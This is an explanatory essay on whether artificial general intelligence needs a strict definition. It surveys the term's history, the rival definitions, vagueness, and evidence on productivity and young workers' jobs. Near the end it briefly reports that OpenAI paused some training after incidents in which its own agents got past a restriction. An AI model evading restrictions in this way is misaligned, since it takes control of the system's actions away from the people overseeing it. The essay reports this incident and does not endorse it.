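# Does AGI need a strict definition if a system's impact is obvious?

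## The question and what a strict definition is

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with broad ability at about human level or above. Narrow AI, by contrast, does one kind of task, such as playing chess. People agree on little else about what AGI means. In September 2026 the president of OpenAI and the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia both said that AGI had arrived, but the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition, a test or a threshold.

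People disagree about whether that omission matters. Some argue that a very capable AI system would change work, science and government so obviously that nobody would need a definition to notice. They think debates over wording distract from the effects, which are what matter.

The other side holds that a loose term lets companies, forecasters and sceptics announce or deny AGI as it suits them, and that nobody can prove them wrong. On this view, people must settle the meaning before the claims begin, because after that every party knows which wording favours it.

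*As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* (Science News, 2025) reports two researchers' views on the question. Ben Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, does not think it matters whether AI models are generally intelligent, and pointed out that AI has already had large effects on society without any agreement about AGI. Arseny Moskvichev of the Santa Fe Institute complained that the goal is so poorly defined that there is no reliable way to recognise it. These remarks do not quite contradict each other, because Recht is talking about the effects of AI and Moskvichev about verifying a claim. Much of the wider dispute is also between people addressing these two different questions. Resolving it requires being clear about what "strict" means, which depends on which of the many definitions of AGI a person has in mind.

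### Where the term came from

The ambition to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) is older than the term. In 1970, the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* (2024). The earliest reported use of the term is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997), which warned that molecular manufacturing and "advanced artificial general intelligence" could destabilise the military balance between states.

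*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, reproduces Mark Gubrud's three-part definition. The systems must match or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, be able to acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and be usable in nearly any operation that would otherwise need a human mind. These parts concern the machinery, the ability and the use, respectively, and later definitions mostly include only one of them.

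Gubrud's phrase did not catch on. A few years afterwards Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book about AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond, and they needed a title. Their working title was "Real AI". Goertzel thought it too provocative, since narrow AI is also real AI in its own sense, as he explains in MIRI's *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He asked friends for something better, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, dates this to "2002 or so"; Burnell and colleagues, who include Legg, say 2001. Neither man knew of Gubrud's paper. (Science News puts the coinage in the mid-20th century, which fits none of these accounts.)

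The term "AGI" distinguished broadly capable machines from single-task systems such as Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Scientific American that single-task systems had won much of the field's attention, and that the term appealed to researchers who wanted to return to the older, broader goal. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI research at the time, remembers it as a put-down of everyone whose work was not explicitly about AGI. The existing label "strong AI" would have sounded even more dismissive, because its opposite is "weak AI". It also already had a meaning in philosophy, where it concerns whether a machine that behaves as if it had a mind really has one.

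Nobody in this circle needed a threshold for deciding when AGI had been achieved. In Goertzel and Pennachin's book, AGI meant systems with a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control that can solve varied complex problems and learn to solve problems they did not know about when they were built. This definition does not compare systems with humans or mention work or money. Goertzel told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026), that "the human level is an arbitrary point". He has also conceded that "general" is a problematic word, since every real system is better at some problems than at others, and that outside abstract mathematics nobody has a fully clear idea of what "intelligence" means. The term worked well enough as a name for a research programme despite these gaps, but they became a problem once people began using it to announce that AGI had arrived.

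### What the current definitions measure

Definitions of AGI can usefully be sorted by what someone has to examine to apply them: the system's effects on the world, its performance on tests, or its internal workings.

Impact-based definitions look at effects, such as the work a system replaces or the money it earns. The best-known definition of AGI leans this way. OpenAI's charter describes "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". (It leans only so far. A system that never left the laboratory could outperform people at their jobs without replacing anyone, so on a literal reading the charter concerns ability, with the economy supplying the list of tasks.)

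*Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) describes a more concrete proposal from Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, who prefers the term "transformative AI". An AI agent passes what Mann calls the Economic Turing Test for a given job if it does the job and an employer then hires it without knowing that it is an AI. He considers transformative AI to have arrived once AI can pass the test for half of all jobs, weighted by money. Nvidia's Jensen Huang used a more modest definition when he told the podcaster Lex Fridman earlier in 2026 that AGI already existed. According to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, he meant an agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building another Nvidia at zero.

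Capability-based definitions define AGI by what a system can do when tested. Google DeepMind describes it as AI that is "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". A 2023 proposal from its researchers grades systems on six levels, from "No AI" to "Superhuman", and separately records whether each is narrow or general. Burnell and colleagues list ten faculties: perception, generation of outputs, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking), executive functions such as planning, problem solving, and social cognition. An evaluator would compare a system with a sample of people on each. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) also uses ten domains, taken from a psychological theory of human ability.

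Two further definitions measure something other than skill at known tasks. The AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. According to Fletcher and Khan, he objects to the usual tests because developers can get high scores by using large amounts of data and narrow tuning, and those scores are then weak evidence of how a system would cope with something new. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and express this as a formula.

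Definitions by inner workings are common in conversation but rarer in company documents. The book's requirement of "self-understanding" is one example. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that many people who say "AGI" mean superhuman intelligence, while others mean something like a machine that is conscious or has a soul. Joscha Bach, another early figure in the field, holds that a truly intelligent system would not have to consume the entire internet or use vast computing power on simple questions, which is partly a requirement about how the system gets its results. DeepMind's researchers deliberately rule out this kind of criterion. Burnell and colleagues score what a system accomplishes and take no position on the mechanism, so that an unfamiliar architecture can qualify on the same terms as a familiar one.

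Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, thinks these differences matter. He compares DeepMind's levels, the psychological battery and Chollet's efficiency measure, and concludes that they measure three separate quantities rather than estimate the same one. That seems right, and it means that better measurement will not bring their results together, as it would if they were estimating one quantity.

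### Two faults: ambiguity and vagueness

A word is ambiguous when it has several meanings. Two people who disagree about whether there is a "bank" at the end of the road may find that one of them meant the side of a river. A word is vague when, even under a single meaning, there are borderline cases to which it neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. "Tall" is vague because some people are borderline cases, even though everyone understands what tallness is.

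"AGI" has both faults. Musser's interviews show the ambiguity. Agüera y Arcas argues that AGI arrived with the first large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots, because users could ask them to do an open-ended range of things. Bach denies that even today's models qualify. The two men may well differ over some facts about these systems, but even if they agreed on all of them, they could still disagree about whether the systems are AGI, since Agüera y Arcas asks how broad a system's abilities are and Bach asks how efficiently it learns. Breadth also varies independently of level of ability, since a pocket calculator is superhuman at a narrow task, while the early language models were general but barely articulate.

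The same thing happened in 2023, when Microsoft researchers reported "sparks" of AGI in OpenAI's model GPT-4. According to Aguilera Briones, critics largely accepted what the model had done but disputed whether it counted. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) traces much of the confusion over whether AGI is here, near or possible to people using different definitions without saying so.

Vagueness is harder to get rid of, and the ancient paradox of the heap shows why. It needs two premises.

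1. A million grains of sand make a heap.
2. If some number of grains makes a heap, then one grain fewer also makes a heap.

Both premises look true, but applying the second 999,999 times leads to the conclusion that a single grain is a heap. The reasoning is valid and the conclusion is absurd, so something must be wrong with the premises. Most people suspect the second, but rejecting it outright means accepting that at some exact number, removing one grain turns a heap into a non-heap. Philosophers have not agreed on a solution. Ordinary speakers can use the word "heap" without one because most of the sand they encounter is either obviously a heap or obviously not.

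The argument applies to AGI almost word for word. Suppose that a system which beats people at ten thousand kinds of cognitive task is AGI. Losing one kind of task, such as crossword setting, can hardly change that, but if we repeat the step often enough, we have to call a pocket calculator AGI. AGI is in one respect harder to define than a heap, because we can look for a heap's boundary by counting interchangeable grains, while tasks differ from one another. Current systems have jagged capabilities, meaning that they are far above human level at some tasks and below it at others. Two systems might therefore beat people at the same number of tasks and still differ in every way that matters to a user, so the count does not settle even roughly whether a system is AGI.

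The phrase "human-level" has both faults. Fletcher and Khan point out that the human in the comparison could be the best person at each task, a person picked at random, an average, or even humanity as a whole. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) goes further and argues that "human-level" has no well-defined reference point, because people differ in education, culture and access to tools, and nobody has agreed on a standard set of tasks or a way to add up abilities. The paper concludes that the phrase is a sociological comparison and cannot serve in a theoretical definition. That conclusion is a little hasty, because psychologists routinely compare individuals with populations by choosing a population and saying which one they chose. Burnell and colleagues do the same, using a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, working under the same conditions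 as the machine.

Writers can resolve ambiguity by saying which meaning they intend or by using a different word for each. Resolving vagueness requires drawing a line, as legislators do when they set an age of majority, even though a slightly different line would have worked as well. Fixing one problem does not fix the other. Suppose a company uses "AGI" to mean skill at office tasks, while a critic uses it to mean learning as efficiently as a child does. If the company sharpens its threshold from "most tasks" to "90 per cent of the tasks on this list", the critic has no reason to change position. If the critic instead agrees, for the sake of argument, to talk about office tasks, the two can still disagree about whether a system that manages 60 per cent of them qualifies. People who ask for a definition of AGI may want either problem fixed, and they do not always say which.

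Neither cure would end the dispute if "intelligence" is what the philosopher W. B. Gallie called an "essentially contested" concept. Competent speakers go on disagreeing about such concepts, which Gallie took from politics, art and morality, because people use the word to praise as well as to describe. Aguilera Briones finds several of Gallie's marks in "intelligence" and leaves open whether it has them all. If it is essentially contested, two camps offered separate words would both want the old one, for the prestige and money attached to it. This is a reason to doubt that everyone will ever accept a single definition, but a much weaker reason to doubt that a definition can work for some limited purpose. Two parties to a contract, for example, can agree on a meaning between themselves without anyone else accepting it.

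### Exact, demanding, checkable

A "strict" definition can be exact, demanding or checkable. An exact definition leaves few or no borderline cases. A demanding definition sets a high bar, even if no one can say precisely where it is. A checkable definition lets outsiders follow a stated procedure and reach the same verdict.

A rule can have one of these qualities without the others. An orchestra that admits only "truly outstanding" violinists has a demanding rule, but many violinists would be borderline cases. If it instead admitted everyone taller than 150 centimetres, the rule would be exact and anyone with a tape measure could check it, but height has nothing to do with playing the violin well. Definitions of AGI show the same pattern.

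OpenAI's charter defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) observes that this wording leaves open which tasks qualify and what "most" means. "Most" usually means more than half, but the charter's wording doesn't settle what to count. Suppose an economy has a hundred occupations and a system outperforms people in sixty of them. Workers in those sixty make up 35 per cent of the workforce and earn 55 per cent of all wages. The system then does most economically valuable work if one counts occupations or wages, but falls well short if one counts workers.

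The charter wording leaves open how to weight different jobs. Mann weights them by money, which removes that uncertainty and shows that a few extra words can sometimes make a definition much clearer. The charter wording also leaves open whether physical work such as plumbing counts. Mitchell told Scientific American that common definitions of AGI lost their connection with the physical world when robots kept struggling with laundry and doorknobs, so a reader in 2026 could interpret the wording either way.

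The charter's definition also doesn't include a procedure that outsiders could use to agree on whether a system is AGI. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said in a 2024 interview that he and his interviewer would probably not agree on the month, or even the year, in which AGI arrived.

Legg and Hutter's formula is at the opposite extreme. They call the quantity universal intelligence and define it like this:

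Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E.

The symbols stand for the following.

- π is the agent whose intelligence is in question. Formally it is a rule that takes everything that has happened so far (observations, rewards, the agent's own actions) and gives the next action, or a probability for each possible action.
- μ is an environment: a game, a puzzle, a job, anything that responds to actions with observations and rewards. Formally it is a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward, given the history.
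- E is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward can never exceed 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect to collect in environment μ, a number between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it. Mathematicians call this Kolmogorov complexity.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of that environment in the total. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, so a 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit environment about a millionth.
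- Υ(π), the Greek letter upsilon, is the resulting score.

The environments in E need weights because one cannot take a plain average over infinitely many of them. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. They want the score to reward agents that reason this way.

A toy calculation shows how the formula can rank a specialist below a weak generalist. Suppose there were only three environments, of 2, 3 and 10 bits, where the 10-bit one is chess. A chess program that earns the full reward at chess and nothing elsewhere scores 1/1,024, or about 0.001. A crude learner that never wins at chess but earns half the available reward in each of the other two environments scores 0.125 + 0.0625 = 0.1875, nearly two hundred times as much. Legg and Hutter reach the same ranking for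 Deep Blue and a basic learning program by argument rather than calculation, and take it as a sign that the formula captures the "general" in general intelligence.

This definition is about as exact as anyone could ask for. Once the programming language for measuring program length is fixed, every agent has exactly one score. But nobody can calculate that score. To be certain that a program is the shortest one for the job, one has to rule out every shorter program, and no general method can determine whether each of those will ever stop. There is therefore no general procedure for calculating K, or for calculating Υ. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, describe the measure as only "asymptotically computable" and accept that building a practical test from it is not straightforward.

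Legg and Hutter knew this and defended it. They write that they are offering a definition, which is separate from a test, and they compare it to the definition of randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity of any kind. Nobody can verify that completely, so statisticians run a finite set of checks. If "random" meant "passes these checks", somebody could build a perfectly regular sequence that passed them all, and it would count as random. Legg and Hutter argue that it is better to define the ideal cleanly and then keep improving the tests. This is a good argument against letting any one test define a concept, but it doesn't help a person who has to decide this year whether a particular system qualifies.

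The formula also leaves AGI undefined, a gap that gets less attention. Υ is an exact scale of intelligence, but Legg and Hutter name no score at which general intelligence begins. The obvious candidate is the human score, but nobody knows what that is. They allow that it might not be especially high compared with some learning algorithms, since much of the brain is specialised for handling signals from human sense organs.

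Exact definitions are not universally accepted either. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor on which the weights depend. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that a definition covering anything computable is not feasible. It also argues that a definition built around human abilities cannot claim to be general, which leaves little room for any definition to be both general and usable. Researchers still use the formula, however. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains what it means by progress in terms of an agent's "hypothetical" Legg–Hutter score, which only requires knowing whether the score rises or falls.

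The third case is a profit target. Documents that reporters obtained are said to tie AGI, for the purposes of Microsoft and OpenAI, to $100 billion in profits. If accountants can agree on whose profits count, this definition is exact, because an auditor can check whether the figure has been reached. But it has no connection with intelligence. A company could reach the target by selling enough subscriptions to a mediocre product, and a lab that gave away a highly intelligent system would never reach it.

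The table sets these definitions side by side, with Mann's test added.

| Definition | What it measures | Exact? | Demanding? | Checkable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Superiority at paid work | No | Yes | No |
| Universal intelligence | Expected reward across all computable environments | Yes, for a fixed programming language | Sets no bar | No, because nobody can compute it |
| Profit target | Money | Yes, given agreed accounts | Yes, as a business goal | Yes |
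| Economic Turing Test | Share of jobs, by money, for which employers would hire the AI | Partly: the length of a trial and the choice of employers are open | Yes | In principle, at great expense |

Nothing stops a definition from being strict in all three senses at once, and Burnell and colleagues supply many of the parts for one. They ask for tasks that developers have not seen, an independent third party to audit both the tasks and the results, and the human comparison group described above. With those in place, one could stipulate that AGI begins where a system beats the median person on all ten faculties, or, for a more demanding version, where it reaches the 99th percentile on all ten. (They describe both profiles and stop short of calling either one AGI.)

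However, not all of the tests exist yet. The researchers acknowledge that there are large gaps in tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and that many good existing tests are public, so a model may have seen the answers in training. They also concede that a model's score depends on its harness, the software that controls its inputs, memory and tools during a test. They compare this to concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. A checkable definition therefore has to specify much more than the word "human".

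All of that takes effort, and whether it is worthwhile depends on what the definition is for. People use the word "AGI" for at least five purposes. Researchers use it to indicate a direction for research, as Goertzel and Legg did. Companies claim to have reached it, and outsiders may want to check the claim. Forecasters predict when it will arrive. Firms write it into contracts that can transfer money or rights on the day it arrives. Governments mention it in strategies and policies, and a regulator who wanted a legal duty to begin at AGI would have to say which systems the duty covers.

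## When the impact of a system is obvious

People would need a definition of AGI for fewer of these purposes if they could simply see that it had arrived. Whether they could see this depends on what has to be obvious, because "obvious impact" combines four separate questions.

- Is it plain that something large has happened?
- Is it plain that a particular AI system caused it?
- To whom is it plain?
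- How soon is it plain?

An impact can be obvious before its cause is known, and it can be obvious to some people before others. When a city loses power, everyone there knows within a second, but engineers may need weeks to find the cause. When a water main leaks slowly, the engineer who watches the meters knows long before the residents do. A government that wants to help people who have lost their jobs may only need to know that the jobs are gone. But someone who wants to recognise a particular system as AGI by its effects also has to know that the system caused them.

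### A milestone that people see only afterwards

In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nobody will be able to observe the arrival of AGI and that little will change on the day. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which many people expect it to resemble. The scientists of the Manhattan Project could be sure whether they had succeeded, because nobody can miss a nuclear explosion, and the bomb affected the world at once by helping to end the Second World War.

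Their reasoning has five steps.

1. AGI matters because of the effects that people expect it to have on the world.
2. Those effects depend on much more than the system's abilities. Companies have to build products, retrain staff and reorganise work, and governments have to change laws.
3. These adjustments take decades, as they did for electricity, computing and the internet.
4. So when a developer releases a system, nobody can yet know whether it will transform the economy.
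5. So people can only establish in retrospect that a system was AGI.

To support the second step, they read OpenAI's phrase about outperforming humans at most economically valuable work as a description of the state of the world, and they call it a category error to test for that in a laboratory. In their example, if a society never lets AI systems run large experiments on people, no system will do a medical researcher's job there, however able it is.

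This goes a little too far, since the charter's wording also fits a system nobody has put to work. Narayanan and Kapoor's practical answer is that nobody could build a simulated workplace messy enough to verify such an ability.

Someone who cares about abilities for their own sake can also reject the first step and say that a good enough test would reveal AGI on the day of release. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that developers can tune systems to beat benchmarks (standard tests) without making them useful. They also point to the reception of o3, an OpenAI model from 2025. The economist Tyler Cowen thought he could recognize AGI on sight and that o3 was AGI, while other people saw a marginal improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor guess that people had different kinds of work in mind, and that the gap between general ability and usefulness varies a lot between them.

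If AI takes decades to transform the economy, historians might agree that it did so and still have no way to tell which model was the first AGI. Developers replace their leading models every few months, so an economy that took twenty years to change would have used dozens of them.

### How fast AI is spreading

The best reply attacks the claim about decades. Electricity needed new wiring and new factories, whereas AI reaches people through computers and internet connections that they already have. Coding agents, which write and edit software with some independence, became generally available only in early 2025, as Eastwood notes in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* About a year later, METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, put the share of commits written by one such agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, at about 4 per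 cent on GitHub. (GitHub is a site where programmers store and share their work, and a commit is a saved batch of changes.)

Other measures of use are higher. *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026) used a classifier trained to recognise AI-written functions in more than 30 million commits, and estimates that AI writes 29 per cent of Python functions in the United States. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), a report by the consultancy McKinsey, found that 40 per cent of respondents from organisations with annual revenues above $1 billion said they were scaling up AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. The leading developers' revenue has also grown steeply, and revenue is harder to dismiss than usage because customers had to pay.

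However, a system can be widely used without having much effect. In the McKinsey survey, the share of respondents who reported any effect of AI on operating profit stayed flat at 37 per cent, and the share of smaller organisations scaling up agents stayed flat at 22 per cent. Both figures are self-reported, from an online survey that drew 1,719 responses from 97 countries in May and June 2026, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*. The researchers who put AI's share of Python functions at 29 per cent estimated that it had raised programmers' quarterly output of code by only 3.6 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor can therefore accept that adoption has been unusually fast and still be right that its consequences lag behind.

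### Whether people can see the effect on their own work

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a study by METR, tested whether programmers can tell if AI helps them. The researchers recruited 16 developers who had worked for an average of five years on large, publicly available software projects, and asked each to list real tasks from their work. The developers predicted how long each task would take with AI and without it. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on that task. The developers recorded their screens as they worked and reported how long each task took.

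Before starting the 246 tasks, the developers predicted that AI would cut their working time by 24 per cent. Afterwards they estimated a cut of 20 per cent, but AI had actually lengthened their working time by 19 per cent on average. Experts also wrongly expected a saving, with economists predicting 39 per cent and machine-learning researchers 38 per cent.

Sixteen developers is a small sample, and METR gives a range of 2 to 39 per cent for the slowdown. But the whole range is a slowdown, so the developers' belief that the tools saved them a lot of time looks wrong. Becker and colleagues do not conclude that AI tools are useless, since these developers knew their projects unusually well, the projects had high standards, and the tools date from the first half of 2025.

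In August 2025 METR began a larger experiment with newer tools, which eventually covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the original study now took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI, though the range ran from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. The 47 new recruits took an estimated 4 per cent less, with a range from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more. Both ranges include no effect, but METR considers the figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their tasks without AI, even for $50 an hour, so some of the keenest users did not take part. Among those who did, 30 to 50 per cent said they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned by coin flip to be done without AI.

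Some developers found the benefit so obvious that they would not provide the comparison that could have demonstrated it to others. They may well have been right, but the developers in the earlier trial had also been confident.

METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but median estimates of how much AI multiplied the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave lower estimates of value than any other group. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could inspect the public output of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the value. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed replied, so the sample was far from random.

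People would probably still notice an enormous effect. Even developers who misjudge an hour-long task by 40 percentage points could hardly miss a system that did a month of their work overnight. But the trials show that impressions are poor evidence of moderate effects, and an economy may experience moderate effects for a long time before enormous ones.

### From written code to finished software

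Effects can also be large at one point in a process and small at the end. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active at the same time the year before, so few people in the comparison group could have been using AI without the researchers' knowledge. The table shows how much each kind of output grew after developers adopted successive generations of AI tools.

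| Output | Multiple of its level before adoption |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 |

Someone counting lines of code would conclude that AI had transformed software development, but the number of releases rose by 30 per cent. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to human bottlenecks, since people still have to review, test and launch what the AI writes.

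They express this as an elasticity of substitution, a number that is higher the more easily one input to production can replace another. At zero, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. They estimate a low value, 0.25, for AI output and human effort. A toy version of the model shows what that implies. Let C be the amount of code and H the human effort spent reviewing it, with equal weight on each.

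Output = (½ × C^(−3) + ½ × H^(−3))^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 corresponds to an elasticity of 0.25. If C and H both start at 1, output is also 1. Doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output to 1.21. Unlimited code raises it only to 1.26, because the first term shrinks to zero and the human term remains. With these numbers, a system that wrote code infinitely fast would increase finished output by about a quarter unless reviewing also sped up.

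The comparison isn't perfect, because developers may adopt new tools when they are about to be busy. To test for this, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on two products unrelated to AI. Commits rose by 14 per cent after developers subscribed to GitHub's paid plan, and by 23 per cent after they started using the packaging tool Docker. The researchers call these effects very small. They are small compared with the rise of about 109 per cent for agents that work alongside a developer, but less so compared with the 36 per cent for early tools that only completed lines of code.

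Demirer and colleagues also looked for the effect among consumers. Since mid-2025, the number of new applications has grown in the Apple App Store, the Chrome Web Store and, to a lesser extent, the Google Play Store, but has changed little on SourceForge, a site for downloading software. Total use of new applications in their first three months did not rise on any of the four. The data don't include software that companies write for themselves, where much of the benefit could be, but members of the public who could see the change only through new apps would have noticed little.

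National statistics take even longer to show an impact. The economist Imas originally wrote in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that the gains measured in individual studies were not yet appearing in aggregate figures. He changed his assessment in March 2026 after a large upward revision to the data, which he thinks shows the first signs of AI's contribution. If he is right, AI was already affecting the whole economy before the official figures showed it.

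### Young workers' jobs

If AI were replacing workers on a large scale, one might expect that at least to be obvious. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses the payroll records of millions of American workers up to June 2026, reports no evidence of widespread job losses across the economy. But in occupations highly exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, employment of people aged 22 to 25 was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with that of young people in less exposed jobs. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

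A 19 per cent gap between the two groups does not necessarily mean that the more exposed group has shrunk. Suppose each group had 100 young workers when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. If the less exposed group has since grown to 110, the exposed group has shrunk to about 89. If the less exposed group has grown to 125, the exposed group has stayed at about 101, and nobody need have lost a job. The 19 per cent measures how far employment in the exposed group is below what it would otherwise have been, which nobody can see by looking at a workplace.

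Economists disagree about the cause. Iscenko and Millet (2026) accept that young workers in these fields are having a hard time but say that blaming AI is a flawed diagnosis. The timing gives some reason to doubt that AI is the cause. According to SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, other researchers have found similar effects on young workers' hiring in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. ChatGPT came out only in the last weeks of that year, so any decline that started earlier needs another explanation. Technology companies might have cut back for other reasons, or the spread of remote work might have changed whom firms hire.

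Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) had tried to rule out both possibilities in the first version of their paper. The pattern survived when they left out technology firms, and again when they left out occupations suited to remote work. The declines were also concentrated in occupations where AI tends to automate tasks rather than help people with them, as expected if AI were the cause. These results make the AI explanation more credible, but the method still compares occupations that differ in many ways besides their exposure to AI. Brookings, a research institute in Washington, describes such studies as correlating an occupation's exposure with its employment trend.

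In 2025, after five months of conflicting evidence, the journalist Thompson wrote in *The Evidence That AI Is Destroying Jobs For Young People* that he was about to change his mind yet again about whether AI was reducing young people's work. The estimated decline was then 13 per cent. The gap has since widened, and Fortune (2026) was still covering the argument over the finding in June. Young job-seekers may have had no doubt that work was scarce, but they could not tell from their own rejections whether AI was the reason.

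### A proof that a machine has checked

Some achievements of AI are much easier to recognise. Suppose a system proves a conjecture that mathematicians have failed to prove for forty years, and writes the proof in Lean, a language that lets computers check proofs. A small program called a kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and the earlier steps. Anyone can run the kernel on their own computer and get the same result, so a sceptic does not have to trust the company that built the system, or even understand the proof.

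People still have to read the formal statement to check that it is really the conjecture mathematicians cared about, because the kernel cannot verify this. The statement is usually far shorter than the proof. The kernel's check also does not show who had the ideas. A mathematician may have supplied the crucial step, so the company would have to release records of the work, or let outsiders repeat it, to show that the system deserved the credit.

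The main difference from the employment and productivity studies is that nobody has to estimate what would have happened without AI, because no proof was known until this week. Mathematicians had also agreed on what would count as success long before the system tried. The result is a single proof that anyone can inspect, whereas a productivity effect is an average over thousands of people.

All of this makes the achievement obvious, but not its impact. A proof may have no effect on the economy for a century, or ever. A narrow system that only proves theorems could produce the same proof, so it does not show that the system is general.

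### Smoke without a fire alarm

Even when many people have good evidence, they may not act on it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, made this argument in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He begins with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in a questionnaire while smoke seeped into the room. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75 per cent of the time. A student sitting with two actors who pretended not to care reported it 10 per cent of the time. In five of eight groups of three real students, nobody reported it, even when the smoke made them cough.

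The usual explanation is that each person looks calm while checking how the others are reacting, and sees only other calm faces. The students could all see the smoke, but they lacked common knowledge, which exists when everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. A fire alarm creates common knowledge. Yudkowsky points out that an alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming from under a door, since most alarms are false. People leave anyway because they know that everyone else has heard it too and that nobody will think them foolish.

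Yudkowsky predicted that there would be no generally accepted warning of AGI before it was running. There would be many signs, but experts would always be able to argue about what they meant. For example, when a computer wins at chess, people learn partly that AI has improved and partly that chess needed less general intelligence than they had thought. Experts also can't reliably tell what is close. Yudkowsky recalls that in 1901, two years before the Wright brothers flew, Wilbur told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away.

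Events in 2026 so far support the prediction, and perhaps a stronger version of it. Yudkowsky made an exception for AGI itself, which he said might be an unmistakable sign. But when the heads of major companies said in September that AGI had arrived, others continued to dispute it, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, himself remarked that there had been no moment everyone recognised. If the claim was true, AGI was not an unmistakable sign. AGI may still turn out to be one if the claim was false, but listeners in September could not tell from the announcement whether it was true.

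Yudkowsky also expected the lack of an alarm to keep people from acting, but the record on this is more mixed. OpenAI paused some of its training in 2026 after incidents involving its own agents, without anybody first agreeing that those agents were AGI. A narrower fact, such as an agent getting past a restriction, was enough. It helped that OpenAI could decide by itself, since getting one company's managers to agree is much easier than getting rival companies and governments to act together when each is watching to see what the others do.

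A fire alarm works for a whole building partly because people agreed in advance what it means. The noise has no natural connection with fire, and people leave when they hear it because they have practised doing so. Companies and governments could likewise agree in advance on a test result that would oblige all of them to act. They would need to make the test checkable, because a result that only half of them accepted as genuine would not create common knowledge. The result would not have to mark the true beginning of AGI.

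## The argument that obvious impact makes a strict definition unnecessary

Some people think nobody needs to settle what AGI means, before or after it arrives. Sam Altman has said so repeatedly. In January 2025 he called AGI "a very sloppy term", according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman*, and said that one could find people who would call each of OpenAI's five levels of progress AGI. That June he told a conference that "mostly the question of what AGI is doesn't matter", as AI Magazine (2025) reports. He thought steady exponential progress mattered much more than the year in which somebody declares victory.

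In August 2025, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-5, an interviewer asked Sam Altman whether the model brought AGI any closer. Newsio's *Sam Altman now says AGI, or human-level AI*, a repost of a CNBC report, quotes his reply that AGI is "not a super useful term". He objected that companies and individuals define it differently. One definition, an AI that does a significant amount of the world's work, is also a problem because the nature of work keeps changing.

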